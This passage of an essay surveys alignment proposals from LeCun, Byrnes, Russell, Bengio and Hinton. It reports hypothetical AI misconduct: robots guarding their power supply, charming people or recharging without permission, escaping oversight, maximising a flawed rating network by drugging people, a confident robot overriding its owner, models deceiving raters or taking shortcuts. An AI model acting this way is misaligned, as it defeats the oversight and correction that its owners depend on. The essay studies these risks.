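The drives in this design come from what LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, calls the *intrinsic cost module*. It does roughly the job of the steering part of an animal's brain, and reduces the machine's situation to a single number that measures discomfort. The paper suggests including counterparts of pain, hunger (a low energy supply) and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain. LeCun had once told the BBC that nobody would build hunger into a robot. A battery gauge is much simpler than an animal's appetite, but it could still give a machine a reason to protect its power supply.

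In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that a robot that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might refuse to recharge it, has a reason to charm them or to find a way of recharging without permission. A curious robot has a similar reason to escape from people who give it nothing new to do. He adds that a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and that leaving out both drives would not be enough, because an ordinary wish to design a better solar cell raises the same problem.

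The kinder drives should counteract these, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write them. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each moment on whether nearby humans are happy, praising the robot or in pain, among other things. Engineers would train a network to imitate the ratings, then fix it permanently inside the module. A robot that strapped people into beds and gave them endless heroin might get the highest rating, because its victims would be happy, grateful and free of pain.

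Better questions might not help, because the machine searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose the network rates 999,999 of a million plans correctly but mistakenly gives the highest score to the one harmful plan. A random choice would almost never land on that plan, but a machine that always takes the highest score would pick it every time. In another of Byrnes's examples, the AI finds that a certain visual texture makes a film intensely pleasing to its kindness network, and then wants to watch the film forever.

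One reader objected that the module would receive the world model's summary of events instead of raw video, which might make the module harder to fool. Byrnes agreed this could help, but replied that people would then have to rate summaries they can't read. He doesn't think the problem is impossible to solve, since human brains have some mechanism that makes most people kind. But that mechanism might need a human body and childhood to work.

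The 2022 paper also says that the module must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can make the machine's behaviour drift. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2019 answer that people will correct a bad objective by changing it. Engineers could install a new module in the next version, but a machine already running with the wrong costs would keep them.

Byrnes's criticism applies less directly to language models, which have no such module. Tice and colleagues made harmful choices less common by adding examples of well-behaved AIs to the training text, without writing any cost functions. But nobody can tell from the result exactly what the model now values.

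### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell does not think that designers can work out the right objective in advance and install it. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Such a machine would also leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −1. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the owner decide.

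- Acting is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, because the owner allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot does best by letting its owner decide whether to switch it off, even if it does not value obedience for its own sake. This result assumes that the robot's goal depends on what the action is worth to the owner, and that the robot is uncertain about that worth. It also assumes that the owner knows whether the action is good, chooses accordingly, and answers in time, and that asking the owner has no downside.

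If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and letting the owner decide is worth *p* − *e*. Letting the owner decide is worth more when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the robot defers as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Robot's confidence (*p*) | Owner's error rate (*e*) | Act | Let owner decide | Better choice |
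|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Act |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Act |

The fourth and fifth rows show the main weakness. As the robot grows more confident, it gains less from asking, and it will override a person who sometimes makes mistakes. That may be reasonable if its confidence is justified. But if it is confident and wrong about what people want, it will stop listening when they most need to correct it.

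The remedy still addresses the problem that LeCun's updates leave open, because an uncertain machine has a reason to accept correction. Nobody has shown how to give a large language model this kind of uncertainty. Giving models an approved way to report obstacles is a cruder measure, but it has some experimental support. The two Gemini models in the office tasks took far fewer shortcuts once they had this option.

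### Should an AI have goals at all?

Bengio has become much more worried since the 2019 exchange. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, he suggests that self-preserving behaviour may come from instrumental goals and from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning also leaves goals unstated. For example, a system rewarded for pleasing human raters may learn to flatter or deceive them.

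His alternative is *Scientist AI*, which his organisation LawZero is developing. Fortune (2026) reports that he is "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. Like Pinker, he separates understanding from wanting, and he proposes building only the first. According to the summary of Bengio (2025), *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system would make predictions without preferring any outcome, as the laws of physics do. Its training data would distinguish verified facts from things people said. "I don't want to die" would be labelled as something a person wrote, and users could ask what the system itself believes.

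LeCun attacked this plan in February 2026, after Bengio had presented it at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. In a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun argued that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason, because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text." He wants machines that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

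The evidence on pretraining supports the point about emulation that LeCun and Bengio both make. LeCun's claim that language models have no objectives fits pretraining better than it fits the later stage, in which developers reward models for finishing tasks. Still, no part of the finished model holds an explicit goal that an engineer could read or edit.

Bengio has also largely agreed with the interviewer Rob Wiblin that Scientist AI is more compatible with agency than people had realised, and told him that he could have explained it better. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, quotes him describing the predictor as a "non-agentic foundation" for a larger system. He has proposed, for example, using it to estimate whether another AI's plan would cause harm, and to block the plan if the risk is too high. LeCun's guardrails would do much the same job, and both would depend on accurate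 predictions and a sound definition of harm. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expresses doubt that the approach would avoid the alignment failures of AI agents.

### Maternal instincts

Hinton proposed adding a drive instead of removing one. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people would not be able to keep a much more intelligent AI submissive because it would find ways around them. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, so he suggested giving AI "maternal instincts." He admitted he did not know how to do this.

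LeCun replied online that this was a simplified version of what he had advocated for years. He named submission to humans and empathy as two of the guardrails that engineers should hard-wire, and compared these to animal instincts. The two men disagree about almost everything else in the debate over AI risk, but both think that intelligence does not automatically bring kindness and that people have to design it in. Zador's recent suggestion that AI needs a few lasting drives rests on the same idea.

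Biology supports them on this point, since rats without a cortex can still raise their young. But maternal care has drawbacks as a model for safe AI. Mothers care mainly for their own young, a mouse under stress may kill some of hers, and a good mother overrules her child. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

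LeCun's two guardrails can conflict for the same reason. If someone asks an AI for help with a fast that will damage their health, submission would lead it to help and empathy would lead it to refuse. Designers would have to decide which guardrail takes priority, then find a way to make the AI follow that order in situations they had not imagined.
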